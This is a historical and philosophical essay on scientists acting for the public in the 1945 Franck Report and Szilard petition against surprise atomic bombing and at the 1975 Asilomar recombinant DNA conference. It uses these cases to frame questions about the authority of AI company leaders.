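# Scientists deciding for humanity, from the Manhattan Project petitions to the Asilomar conference and AI

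## The two episodes and the question of who authorizes experts

In November 2025 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of its rival OpenAI. Amodei answered that no one had (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2025). Two groups of scientists had faced a version of that question in the twentieth century. In 1945 physicists, chemists and biologists who had worked in secret on the atomic bomb for the United States government tried to influence how the government would use it. In 1974 molecular biologists who had learned to join genes from different species postponed some of their own experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on conditions for going ahead. Both groups knew of a possible danger to people who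 had never heard of it and had not chosen them to act on it.

### The atomic bomb, May to August 1945

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It cost $2 billion, according to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it and answered to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The scientists worked at several sites. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed and assembled the bomb. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago employed James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had pressed the US to start a bomb project.

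Harry Truman became President on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. On 25 April Stimson explained the project to him and mentioned plans for a committee to recommend policy on atomic energy. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) includes the memorandum he used that day, which describes a committee concerned mostly with what would follow the war. It would make proposals to the government and Congress once secrecy had lifted, and advise on the War Department's preparations before then. Stimson set up the committee in early May with Truman's approval, and it was called the Interim Committee because a permanent body was meant to replace it.

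Accounts differ on whether the Committee's task included the use of the bomb against Japan. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes its official function, which was to report on "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to make recommendations on postwar research, controls and legislation. That wording does not cover the use of the bomb. However, the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the proper wartime use of atomic weapons first among the Committee's duties. Either way, the Committee took up the subject within a month.

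Stimson chaired the Committee. The other members were his assistant George Harrison, James Byrnes as Truman's personal representative, Ralph Bard from the Navy Department, William Clayton from the State Department, and Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who all ran wartime research. Four physicists from the project advised them as the Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. Stimson called the Committee's function "entirely advisory" and wrote that he had reached similar conclusions independently. In a remark that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, Groves said more bluntly that its purpose was less to get advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. If he was right, the Committee existed partly to give civilian authority to a decision that others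 were already preparing.

The main dates of that summer are these.

- 7 May: Germany surrendered, which ended the fear of a German bomb that had moved scientists to start the work.
- 9 May: The Interim Committee held the first of its eight meetings.
- 31 May: The Committee met with the Scientific Panel. Stimson invited everyone present to speak on any side of the subject, political as well as scientific.
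- 1 June: The Committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant with workers' homes around it. Bard later withdrew his agreement to the lack of warning.
- 2 June: Arthur Compton told scientists at the Met Lab what the Committee had concluded.
- 11 June: Seven Met Lab scientists under Franck's chairmanship finished a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan, now known as the Franck Report.
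- 16 June: The Scientific Panel reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and on 21 June the Interim Committee held to its recommendation.
- 16 July: The project exploded the first atomic device in the New Mexico desert, in the test code-named Trinity.
- 17 July: Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Met Lab addressed a petition to Truman, asking him to restrict the bomb's use.
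- 6 August: An American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another bombed Nagasaki. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1977

Recombinant DNA is made in the laboratory by joining genetic material from different organisms. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and his collaborators started with plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome. They joined two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, where it copied itself and expressed the genes of both. Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes* that researchers soon did the same with genes from an unrelated bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then with genes from a toad. The method seemed likely to work with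 DNA from almost any source, including viruses that infect animals, and nobody yet knew how all the resulting organisms would behave outside a test tube.

These biologists had more freedom than the physicists. Most of them worked for universities, often on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much American medical research. They had not sworn secrecy, so they could publish their worries in a journal, and they could stop an experiment without military permission.

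- Summer 1973: Scientists at a research conference on nucleic acids voted to raise the alarm. The two chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences and asked it to set up a study committee.
- July 1974: That committee, under Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter calling for a moratorium, a voluntary and temporary halt to certain experiments.
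- October 1974: The federal government established an advisory committee at the NIH to work out guidelines.
- 24 to 27 February 1975: About 150 people, among them 16 members of the press and four lawyers, attended the Asilomar conference. The participants recommended that most of the work go ahead under containment, meaning physical barriers or weakened host organisms that would keep an engineered organism from escaping or surviving outside.
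- 23 June 1976: The NIH issued its guidelines, which drew largely on the Asilomar discussions, as the history *Asilomar Goes Underground* records. On the same day, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held its first public hearing on the research.
- 7 July 1976: After a second hearing the council imposed a moratorium of its own. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* gives its length as three months, with a later extension of four. The council also created a citizens' board to study the matter.
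- January and February 1977: After 75 hours of testimony the board found unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The council then wrote almost all of its recommendations into law, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts.

### Warning, advising, petitioning, binding oneself and deciding

These scientists acted in at least five different ways, which are easy to group together as "speaking out" or "taking responsibility". Experts can warn people of a danger. They can advise whoever has to choose by recommending a course. They can petition an authority, asking it on the record to use its power in a particular way. They can bind themselves to do, or not do, something within their own control. And they can decide for others, so that their own action settles what happens to people who had no part in the choice.

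*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was mainly a warning, though it also gave advice that the Interim Committee had not requested. The Committee had asked the Scientific Panel for comments, as *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) notes at the start. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) appealed to Truman as Commander-in-Chief, the one person who could give the order Szilard wanted. Berg and his colleagues bound themselves by postponing their own experiments. Truman decided for others when he let the bombing go ahead, and his office entitled him to do so. A biologist who ran a dangerous experiment in a crowded city without telling the neighbours would also be deciding for others, but without such an office.

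Why does the office matter in one case and not in the rest? Suppose six households share a well, and one of the neighbours, a chemist, finds a trace of solvent in the water. She can tell the other five households, recommend a filter if they ask her what to do, write to the county asking it to close the well, and stop drinking from it herself. In doing these things, she decides nothing for her neighbours. They can buy the filter or ignore her, and if the county closes the well, the county has made that decision, under whatever law lets it do so.

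Now suppose she goes out at night and pours in a chemical she believes will neutralize the solvent. Even if her chemistry is faultless, one family might have preferred a small risk of illness to drinking the remedy. No water test could prove them wrong, because they disagree with her about which risks are worth taking. She can warn the families without anyone's permission, but to treat the well on their behalf she needs authority, perhaps from a vote of the six households or an order from the county.

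Her act at night was self-authorization, which means acting for others on a matter that concerns them because one judges that one may, without authority from them or their institutions. Self-authorization is not wrong by definition. If she had found cyanide late in the evening, with no time to wake anyone, most of the neighbours would presumably have thanked her for capping the well. She would owe them an explanation of why she could not ask first.

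The boundaries are less firm than the example suggests. If the chemist owns the only pump, her private decision to stop using it cuts off everyone's water. If the neighbours cannot understand her results, her advice may settle the matter as surely as locking the pump would. A petition comes close to self-authorization when the signers claim to speak for people who know nothing about the subject. A warning requires no authority over anyone, but the person giving it may still need to be released from a duty of secrecy. The cover of the Franck Report carries a notice that the law forbade revealing its contents to an unauthorized person, so Franck's group could lawfully warn officials but not the public.

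A commitment binds the speaker to act or refrain, while a request asks someone else to act and binds the speaker to nothing. Szilard's petition consisted of requests. Its signers asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless Japan had first learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them, but they promised nothing about their own work. The members of Berg's committee committed to deferring certain experiments and asked scientists everywhere to join them. Outsiders can check whether people have kept a commitment. When someone makes a request, they may give up nothing, and outsiders can check only whether somebody else complied.

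Ratification is the later adoption of an expert group's decision by a body with public authority. The clearest case in either episode is the NIH guidelines of 1976, in which a federal agency adopted much of what a meeting of scientists had worked out. The Cambridge vote is a looser case. Dalton wrote in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council "ratified" its board's proposals, but the council had created that board and filled it with citizens. Ratification gives a rule public standing from then on, but it cannot establish that the group had any standing when it first acted. By the time a public body takes up the matter, the experts may already have narrowed its choices.

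### Knowledge, power and the right to decide

Cooper's question rests on the idea that having the most knowledge, or the power to decide, is different from having the right to decide. Knowledge here means understanding what a technology can do, and power means being able to bring about an outcome or stop it. The right to decide comes from the people the decision affects, or from institutions that act for them.

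In the spring of 1945, the right to decide about the bomb and knowledge of it lay with different people. As a senator, Truman had accepted Stimson's refusal to tell him what the project was, so he entered office with the right to decide about a weapon he knew almost nothing about. The Met Lab scientists knew a great deal about it but had no say. Historians also disagree about how much Truman really decided, as Burr (2005) describes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". In Bernstein's and Norris's accounts, Groves and his planners had done much of the deciding before Truman gave the matter much thought.

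The biologists of 1974 had both knowledge and power, because anyone with the skill and a laboratory could run the experiments or decline to. No law had yet established whether they also had the right to decide what risk their neighbours should face.

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable AI models and are in a similar position. The precedents come up because the people who understand the technology best are again building it, and because some of them describe the stakes in terms that recall 1945. In a January 2026 essay, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". CBS News noted in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that when Cooper interviewed him, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test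 their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

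## The Franck Report and the duty to warn

By the spring of 1945 the Met Lab had solved most of its problems for the Manhattan Project, and its staff had time to discuss what would follow the war. The Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers 2002) recounts that the younger scientists got around this order by scheduling meetings in a small room with a large anteroom, where the people waiting held their own discussion. Some senior researchers had already described their hopes for nuclear medicine, power reactors and international regulation of atomic weapons in a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" of November 1944, using "nucleonics" to mean nuclear science and technology (Eilbert 2025, *Nucleonics*).

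A briefing on 2 June by Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, set off what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a flurry of activity. The committee that produced the report consisted of Franck, Szilard, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson and J. C. Stearns. Rabinowitch wrote the text but later credited Franck and Szilard with its stress on not using the bomb against Japan. Franck had let himself be recruited into Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, and in *Not just Oppenheimer* his grandson von Hippel (2024) connects that experience with his later sense of responsibility.

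It is uncertain how much the seven knew about the decision they hoped to influence. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Compton reported the Interim Committee's findings to the Met Lab. Byers thinks Compton told senior staff that the Committee existed but withheld its advice to use the bomb soon. The Franck Report fits Byers's version a little better, since it welcomes the Committee's creation and never mentions a recommendation, though tact would also explain the omission.

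Eilbert also cautions against reading the report purely as an act of conscience. Franck's private and professional papers were mixed together when they reached the University of Chicago's archive, which he argues encourages historians to look for individual moral feeling and overlook institutional interests. The seven had such interests. By their own account, they took up politics because they could not otherwise make suggestions about how to organize their field after the war.

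### A duty to speak

In the preamble to the Franck Report, Franck and his colleagues explain why anyone should listen to them. Their reasoning can be set out as the following premises.

1. The scientists on the project "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy".
2. Events have nevertheless made them a small group of citizens who know of a grave danger to their own country and to every other.
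3. The rest of mankind is unaware of that danger.
4. They understand the science, and they have thought for a long time about its political consequences.
5. Therefore they have a duty to urge the government to recognize the problem, study it and prepare the necessary decisions, and an obligation to offer some suggestions.

The Franck Report reaches its conclusion only with the help of an unstated principle, the duty to warn. Roughly, a person who knows of a grave danger to others, when those others do not, ought to tell somebody who can act on it. A hiker who finds that a flood has carried away a bridge has this duty towards the drivers coming up the road, whether or not she knows anything about bridges. The duty lapses if the drivers already know, and warning them gives her no say in what they do next.

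The first premise and the conclusion are consistent, since a warning needs no authority over policy. The Franck Report describes international control as a subject for "statesmen and international lawyers", to whom the scientists can offer only preliminary ideas. It also argues that the country's highest political and military leaders, not "military tacticians alone", should decide whether to use the bomb. This claim about jurisdiction goes beyond a warning. But it assigns the decision to people who held public office, and would not have given a vote to any of the seven scientists who wrote the report.

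The Franck Report's preamble also describes a separate responsibility, which comes from having made the bomb. It says that scientists in the past could disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that the bomb's makers cannot because its dangers are so much greater. A typist who had read the project's files would have shared their duty to warn but not this responsibility, which might call for more than speech. The report's seven signatories promised no step like that of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos who decided to leave the project in 1944, after intelligence had shown that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

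The duty to warn arose from mankind's ignorance of the danger, but the seven members of Franck's group were writing a secret document, of which the surviving original is number 2 of six copies. The officials they could lawfully address already knew of the danger in outline. At its meeting of 31 May, the Interim Committee had discussed whether to inform the Soviet Union and how to cooperate with friendly powers, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. On 6 June, Stimson had told Truman that he worried about what area bombing was doing to America's reputation. The group could not lawfully warn the people who knew nothing, but it could still offer the officials an argument.

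### The argument against a surprise attack

The Franck Report begins its argument by asking whether the United States could be safe from atomic weapons without an international agreement. It considers three ways of avoiding or surviving an arms race and rejects all of them.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail because the basic facts were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the essentials in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue related work.

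An attempt to monopolize uranium would also fail. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had large reserves of its own.

The third hope was to stay ahead by industrial strength. The Franck Report replies that this would only yield more and better bombs, which would not protect a city from a rival's first one. A rival who feared being outnumbered might be more tempted to strike without warning, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. The only remaining defence the report identifies is to disperse the country's industry and urban population so that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. It admits the "staggering difficulties" of this and seems to include it mainly to show what would be necessary without an agreement.

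Everything therefore turns on the prospects for international control, and from this point the argument divides.

The Franck Report first considers the case in which international control of atomic weapons is possible. Every nation has reason to dread atomic war, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. A government that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then suddenly used it on a city would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The report therefore recommends demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations (the wartime allies, who were then founding the organization of that name). America could then tell the world that it had held such a weapon and had not used it. The report would still allow the bombing of Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and American opinion approved, and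 perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a stated area.

If international control is unlikely, the Franck Report argues, the United States should delay the first explosion that the world hears about for as long as it can, because that explosion will start the arms race. The report expects new methods of production to give the country a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the country would gain by leaving its rivals to guess whether "the thing does work", so even a demonstration would probably be a mistake. The report makes an exception if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without seeing a result, since delay might then lose the country its lead.

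The two branches lead to opposite recommendations, showing the bomb and hiding it, and share only the conclusion that the government should not drop it on Japan without warning. The argument is clever because a reader can accept that conclusion without first settling how likely control is. However, the second branch rests on national advantage, and the Franck Report says that it holds "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Perhaps the committee judged that this was the way to reach a Secretary of War, but it fits poorly with the preamble. The preamble bases the scientists' duty on the fact that mankind did not know of its danger, yet the second branch advises the government to keep mankind from knowing for several more years if the outlook for control is poor.

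The argument also requires a surprise attack to do more harm than good on both branches, and the good might include an earlier end to the war. Compton made this objection in the note he attached to the report. He wrote that the Franck Report had not mentioned "the probable net saving of many lives", nor the fact that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in another war. Byers replies that the report had considered both points. She is right that it did not ignore the first, since it refers more than once to saving American lives. But it suggests only that later losses may outweigh that saving, and it gives no figures, so the comparison remains open. Compton's second point is harder to dismiss than Byers allows. A demonstration would have given the world some warning, though perhaps a faint one compared with a burned city, while the policy of concealment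 would have given none.

### Public opinion and consent

The Franck Report appeals to public opinion twice, and treats it differently each time. Franck and his colleagues first cite recent polls in which Americans disapproved of using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war. They infer that a public that understood atomic explosives might well not support the United States being the first to use them.

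The Franck Report correctly cited polls showing that most Americans disapproved of using gas, but the majority was shrinking. The National WWII Museum gives disapproval as 75 per cent in September 1944, 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June, the month of the report. The comparison between gas and the atomic bomb is also weaker than it looks. The report attributes some of the revulsion against gas to an "irrational element in mass psychology", as gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets, and that revulsion need not carry over to an explosive. The report's claims about public opinion also become stronger. It first calls public support for using the bomb "not at all certain", but later says that "one can be certain" the public will back every attempt to make its use impossible.

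Between 10 and 15 August 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. This does not quite refute the Franck committee's guess about what an informed public would think before the bomb was used, because Gallup questioned people as the war was ending, when few can have known much about the bomb's effects. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, reported by The Japan Times, only 35 per cent called the bombings justified, while 31 per cent called them unjustified and 33 per cent were not sure.

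In June 1945, the Met Lab scientists could only guess whether Americans would consent, and even a correct guess would not have been the public's own decision. Americans have given pollsters very different answers on this question, depending on when they were asked and what had happened by then.

The Franck Report's second appeal comes closer to consent. The report argues that the government could demonstrate the bomb first, then take account of opinion at home and abroad before deciding whether to use it in the war. Other nations might then "assume a share of the responsibility". This would mean asking people instead of predicting their answer, but it would leave out some of the people who should be asked. Japan was not among the United Nations, and approval from Washington's allies could spread the blame for destroying a Japanese city without the consent of the people who lived there. An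 ultimatum would have offered the Japanese a choice, but under threat. Szilard later objected to that too, saying in a 1960 interview that Byers quotes that forcing an end to a war by threatening violence was in a sense just as immoral as using it.

### The forecasts and what happened

Franck and colleagues predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Officials with access to far more intelligence made less accurate predictions. American agencies gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and a history published by the CIA notes that they repeated this estimate in a report they circulated five days before the test. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* records that Groves expected the Soviet Union to take twenty years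 and that Truman thought it would never succeed.

Some of the report's accuracy was luck. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb and key facts about how to detonate it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarizes research in Soviet archives by the historian David Holloway, who puts the likely date of a Soviet bomb without spying at 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, the report's prediction was two or three years too early, and the official estimate of 1953 was at least as close. Holloway's account strongly supports the report's underlying claim that a capable country could do the work without American secrets.

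The Franck Report also warned that the nuclear arms race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin's State Defense Committee (1945) ordered a special body created under Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, to produce an atomic bomb. The order provided for the use of uranium from Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which bears out the report's warning about raw materials.

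Holloway's findings count against the hopeful half of the argument. He concludes that Stalin would probably not have agreed to international control even if the Americans had told him about the bomb before using it, because he would still have wanted one of his own. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) suggests that the bombings might have been prevented if the government had listened. That may be true, but an arms race could still have followed.

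The pessimistic half of the report's argument holds up better. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet leaders had good intelligence about the American project but felt no urgency, apparently because Beria suspected the intelligence was a trick to make him waste resources. Afterwards, Stalin told the scientific head of the Soviet programme to ask for whatever he liked. The Franck Report had foreseen this effect when it described rivals entering the race reluctantly because they had only guesswork to go on. But demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers on a barren island would also have ended the guesswork. If Holloway is right, the report's best-known proposal would have set off the race without securing the agreement.

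The Franck Report also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will or ability to resist, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced its main cities to ashes. Japan surrendered within ten days of Hiroshima, but historians disagree about whether this proved the report wrong. Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007) disputes the view of Sadao Asada and Richard Frank that Hiroshima did more to bring about the surrender than the Soviet Union's entry into the war. One of his reasons, similar to the seven scientists', is that firebombing had accustomed Japan's leaders to the loss of cities. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Debate over the Japanese Surrender* (2016) also describes Herbert Bix's view that the bomb gave those leaders an excuse to end a war they already wanted to end. Hasegawa's critics complain that he relies too much on guesswork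 about the Japanese cabinet's deliberations, and the surviving evidence may not be good enough to settle the matter.

### Delivery, censorship and publication

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, along with a covering note from Compton. The National Security Archive describes Compton as raising doubts about the report while urging Stimson to study it, but Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken its effect, since he assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider it and report back within days. The Panel reported on 16 June and advised the opposite of what the Franck Report had recommended.

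Nobody has established whether Stimson read the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarized its main arguments for him in a memorandum of 26 June. By then the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its recommendation. Rabinowitch remembered the silence from Washington as "a kind of soundproof wall".

Franck's committee kept its warning secret even when it got no answer. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had made a similar choice. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb, and Churchill was angry enough to say that Bohr "ought to be confined". Albert Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr write privately to leading scientists they knew in the main countries. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime secrecy. The case for the committee's silence is that a leak would have put its members' judgement in place of the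 government's on a matter of war. But the silence also meant that the people in danger learned of the warning only when it was too late to act on it.

In January 1946, during a campaign by Chicago scientists for civilian control of atomic energy, Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the censorship that followed. In February the Manhattan Project's censors gave Rabinowitch eight changes to make, and in May the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal he had helped to found, printed the altered text. Some changes were technical, such as removing references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material. Others had no technical purpose that Wellerstein can find. The censors cut a sentence describing the manner of the bomb's first appearance as "of great, perhaps fateful importance", and another warning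 that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. They also softened the remark about "military tacticians" to one about "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

The censors blotted out one sentence so heavily, with ink and typed crosses, that it was missing from every published version Wellerstein could find. He deciphered it in 2014 from an original in the National Archives, and is sure of every word but "nascent". In it, the seven committee members feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany".

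## The Szilard petition and speaking for a public that has not been told

Three weeks after Franck took his committee's report to Washington, Szilard began a petition to Truman. He had already failed to reach two presidents. Byers recounts that Roosevelt died with Einstein's letter introducing Szilard unopened on his desk. When Szilard took his memorandum to Byrnes that spring, Byrnes refused to show it to Truman. Then telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos stopped, and Szilard guessed that a test was near. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* quotes Szilard's recollection that by this time he thought it impossible to talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities. He still wanted the scientists to go on record against it.

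### The drafts of 3 July and 17 July

*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), the first version, asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Szilard called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities", and wrote that American aircraft over Japan were already using methods that Americans had condemned when Germany bombed England. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

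Szilard then rewrote the petition to win more support. He replaced the passages on ruthlessness with a warning that American cities would be in constant danger of sudden annihilation if rival powers held such weapons without any control. He added that America's lead carried an "obligation of restraint". He also changed the request. In the version of 17 July, he and his 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

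Accounts differ on how much Szilard gave up between the first draft of his petition and the later version. Compton wrote in his memoirs that the first draft had called for "outright rejection" of the bomb and that other scientists had made Szilard back down. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, replies that both versions were conditional and that the changes were mostly of tone. The body of the first draft supports Kirstein, since it says the bomb should not be used, "at least not unless" Japan has heard the terms and had a chance to surrender. But its last paragraph, which asks Truman for a ruling, makes no such exception. If Truman had granted it, he would have had to wait for a new phase of the war before using the bomb, whereas the later wording would have let him use it as soon as Japan rejected the terms.

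The petition may have lost some supporters when it was rewritten. A list in Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library names 21 of the people who signed the first draft, and six of them, including the chemist Warren Johnson and the physicist Karl Darrow, are not among the seventy who signed the final version. Szilard usually gave the final total as 67, but Kirstein found seventy names across nine copies that had circulated in different divisions of the laboratory.

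Neither version of the petition asked the government to demonstrate the bomb or to tell Japan that a new weapon existed, although later writers often credited Szilard with asking for a demonstration. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning the bomb, and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed them two days later. It is debatable whether the terms were detailed enough, since they left out the future of the Emperor, but Truman may well have met the petition's main condition without having read the petition.

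### A sample of the population

Szilard sent the first draft of the petition to colleagues at other sites with a covering letter. In the letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he argued that the scientists had no excuse for silence. Many Americans blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their government's acts, although a German who protested risked life and liberty. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge of the project.

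He then argued that those who had worked on atomic power had a greater responsibility because Americans did not know about the choice the country faced. They were, he wrote, "a sample of the population", and nobody outside the project knew enough to have a view.

The comparison with Germany does not require the scientists to speak for anyone else, because a person can be wrong to stay silent about an act she has helped make possible, whatever other people think of it. The argument from the public's ignorance requires more, because it substitutes the scientists' opinion for a public opinion that could not yet exist. The scientists would have to judge roughly as other Americans would and know enough to judge well. That likeness and knowledge would also have to give them some standing to speak for the public.

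The seventy signers were a poor sample of the public. A pollster tries to give everyone in a population a known chance of selection, so that selection doesn't depend on their opinions. The Army had recruited the Met Lab's staff for their scientific skill and checked them for security. Nearly all the signers were scientists or their assistants. Ten were women, and two were soldiers whom the Army had assigned to technical work. They had also spent months or years making the bomb, which might have left them with guilt or pride that an outsider would not have felt. Because they had chosen to sign, they were not a fair sample of the Met Lab either.

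At Oak Ridge, people who knew about the bomb disagreed about the conditions for using it. The physicist Eugene Wigner took Szilard's petition to the Clinton Laboratories, where scientists had worked out how to separate plutonium. Officers soon stopped it from circulating, on the ground that it implied a usable weapon existed. On 13 July, eighteen of the staff signed a statement agreeing with most of Szilard's draft but replacing its last paragraph. They would have let Truman use the bomb if Japan had been given convincing warnings of a new weapon and offered terms that allowed for peaceful development, and if America's allies shared the responsibility. In a separate text, Gest and 66 others asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction".

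Two more of the Oak Ridge staff, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition. They wrote that Szilard had allowed that the bomb might be justified if the nation's life were in danger, and that the men doing the fighting were part of the nation. In their view, the government should use the bomb at once if it could save "even a handful of American lives". They added that their sentiments represented "more truly those of the majority of Americans", especially people with sons and daughters in the Pacific.

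This is awkward for Szilard's argument, because Parker and Ballantine belonged to the same small group of informed citizens and, by his reasoning, had the same claim to express what the public would think. They may have guessed it better than he did, since a large majority told Gallup in August that they approved of the bombing. But they hadn't consulted the public either. Szilard's reasoning would entitle insiders with opposite views to speak for the country.

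The scientists' knowledge was also narrower than the letter implied. They understood what the bomb would do to a city, but they had not seen the invasion plans or the intelligence on Japan's government. If Byers is right, Compton had also kept the Met Lab from learning that the Interim Committee had advised using the bomb soon. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that Groves's policy of telling each worker only what the job required left many people on the project unaware that they were making a bomb, so fairly few at any site knew enough to consider signing.

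Szilard partly conceded the point. In his covering letter, he explained that he had left out arguments of "expediency", for and against, because they would need a thorough analysis of America's position after the war. He had such arguments ready in drafts of a letter to Stimson, now among his papers. The drafts repeat the Franck Report's warning of an arms race and predict that within ten years other countries might have bombs able to destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city. They also show that his supporters disagreed about whether to demonstrate the weapon early, to avoid the distrust that secrecy might cause, or late, when an agreement with Russia might be easier to reach. Arguing on moral grounds avoided that disagreement and seemed to require no secret information. But the petition's moral case still depended on how Japan would respond to published terms, and a chemist in Chicago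 knew little more about that than anyone who read the newspapers.

Even if the scientists had been a perfect sample of the public and had known everything relevant, they would not have been its representatives. Imagine that twelve residents of a valley, waiting in a county office, overhear a secret plan to flood it. They can object on their own behalf and truthfully report that all twelve object. If the county had picked them by lot, their reaction would be good evidence of what the whole valley would think. But they still could not answer for the valley, because the other residents had not asked them to and could not replace them if they got it wrong. A jury also consists of a few people who hear what the rest do not, but it has authority because a law sets out how jurors are chosen and what they may decide.

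A more modest version of Szilard's argument still holds. Truman was about to act on advice from a small circle of officials and the scientists they had picked. The petition could have shown him that some Americans who knew about the bomb but had no part in advising him thought it wrong to use it without offering Japan terms. Szilard claimed about as much in August 1945, when he tried to publish the text in *Science* and told the editor that the signers were "at least a substantial minority" of the scientists at one of the project's laboratories.

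### The Chicago poll

Compton wanted his own count, so he asked Farrington Daniels, who was running the Met Lab under him, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took the questions to eight section chiefs and asked them to show them to "some of the members of their group". Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope.

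| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
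| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the top two rows together and wrote in his memoirs that 61 per cent of those who replied had favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". That is a fair total, since 92 of the 150 chose an option that began with military action in Japan. It is just as fair to say that 124 of the 150, or 83 per cent, chose an option with some demonstration before full use or instead of it, because 69 people count towards both totals.

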